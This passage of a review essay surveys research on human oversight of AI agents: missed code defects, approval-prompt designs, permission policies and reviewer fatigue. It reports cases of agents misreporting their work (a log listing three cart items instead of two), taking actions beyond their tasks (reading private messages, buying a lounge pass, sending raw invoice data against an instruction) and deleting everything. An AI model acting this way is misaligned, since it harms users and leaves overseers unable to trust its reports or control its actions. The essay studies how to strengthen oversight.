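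In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

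A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the difference between 50% and 9% remained after adjusting for difficulty. Participants did not become better reviewers overall, since they fixed about 39% of silent defects before their first visible failure and 40% afterwards. The quick return to trust fits the 1993 finding that people check software less when it performs steadily, but six people are too few to establish how fast it happens.

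Feedback may help more. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but those checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice probably explains part of the improvement, but the study can't separate its effect from that of feedback because no group continued without feedback.

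Checking can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. Recchia and colleagues had people assess an AI system's answers by searching online, and the participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Spending time on a search may make reviewers more confident regardless of what they find.

### Showing people the right information

An approval prompt often omits what the reviewer needs to know. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a report and later asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the report can see that sending it breaks the instruction.

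Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each display, made 12 decisions each:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
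| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display included, for example, a statement that the attachment contained material from the raw invoice rows, with links to the supporting log events. It did not show whether the action was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 when the researchers organised the same facts around the consequence. The second drop is uncertain because, after adjustment, the plausible range ran from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the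 reorganised version.

Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which must have kept people alert. Even with the shortest description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous prompts when only one prompt in a session was dangerous. The people and the requests also differed, so the rarity of dangerous prompts may not explain the whole gap.

When unsafe requests are rare, a cautious reviewer also refuses many harmless requests for each unsafe one stopped. People using the best display refused about 14% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and they behaved the same way, they would refuse about 142 harmless requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the unsafe one. Reading all 1,000 at 33 seconds each would take more than nine hours. In practice, people would soon start approving requests faster, and the figures from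 the experiment would no longer apply.

Better displays can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, the agent's log showed three items added to a shopping cart when there were only two, and the user who read the log believed it. In a harder task, comparing the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result despite human supervision.

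The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In the third study, people judged whether finished answers were correct. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, down from 271 with the old one. But when they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

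The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence, because a tick appeared whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that their study was small, and participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

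Another interface, *AgentGUI* (2026), helped eight people answer questions about long records of agents' work in an average of 90 seconds instead of 145. The questions tested whether people could find and understand information. People need to do this to notice an error, but they also need a reason to ask the right question.

### Rules set in advance

Users could also decide once what an agent may do, instead of judging each action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks the user had set and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

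One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had passed on, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action | AI reviewer first | User's own rules |
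|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that set its own rules blocked the least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Participants in all three groups still reported a high sense of control.

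Some of the 67% is due to a selection effect. People who strongly objected to a type of action could set it to "never", which left more willing people to answer the prompts. But this cannot explain why the group blocked fewer excessive actions in total, since that total includes the actions its "never" rules stopped.

An action labeled "excessive" is also not always unwanted. About 90% of the people asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, although nobody had requested the call. The day in the study was imaginary, so participants risked no real money or private messages. After random assignment had ended, Yan recruited some people only for the group with its own rules, but found a similar result when excluding them.

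A "never" rule enforced by software is a hard limit, while "ask" is closer to Citigroup's soft warnings. In the imaginary day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They could not have known this in advance, and a broad ban can stop useful work. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times while still asking about new recipients.

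### Worn down or more selective

Researchers disagree about what happens to people who supervise agents for months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, users have to simultaneously pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of information and judge each request. They come to rely on shortcuts, and they lose the practice they need to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

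Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of users' approval, and tired users may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training could therefore favour confident summaries that hide problems, which would make checking harder for later users. The paper does not measure whether this has happened.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%. But the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, which is closer to supervisory control.

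The usage figures may have less favourable explanations. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the move away from it may be people adjusting the product to their taste. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often, since the rate rises only from one turn in 20 to about one in 11. Some of that rise may come from users who have turned off the prompts, because they can no longer refuse an action and have to interrupt instead. People who had problems with the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced users.

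The figures also don't show why users interrupted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may therefore get better at keeping an agent on course but not at stopping a rare dangerous command. Users also need time to interrupt, and the PocketOS agent deleted everything in nine seconds.

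The experiments support part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. The lower refusal rate in long sessions is consistent with people tiring within hours, but it cannot show that they lose skill over months. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, so a loss of programming skill would probably matter. However, the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship to success.

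Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a person using a search engine evaluates the results it returns, whereas a person overseeing an agent has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that no display can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion. They recommend breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewing related actions together. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's.

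They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, which would let an employer measure the problem directly. A reviewer who catches 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, would refuse about three of 20 harmless test prompts spread over several weeks. That would be enough to show that the approvals provided little protection. The employer would have to choose errors that resemble the dangerous ones, and staff might reasonably worry that managers would use the scores to judge their performance.
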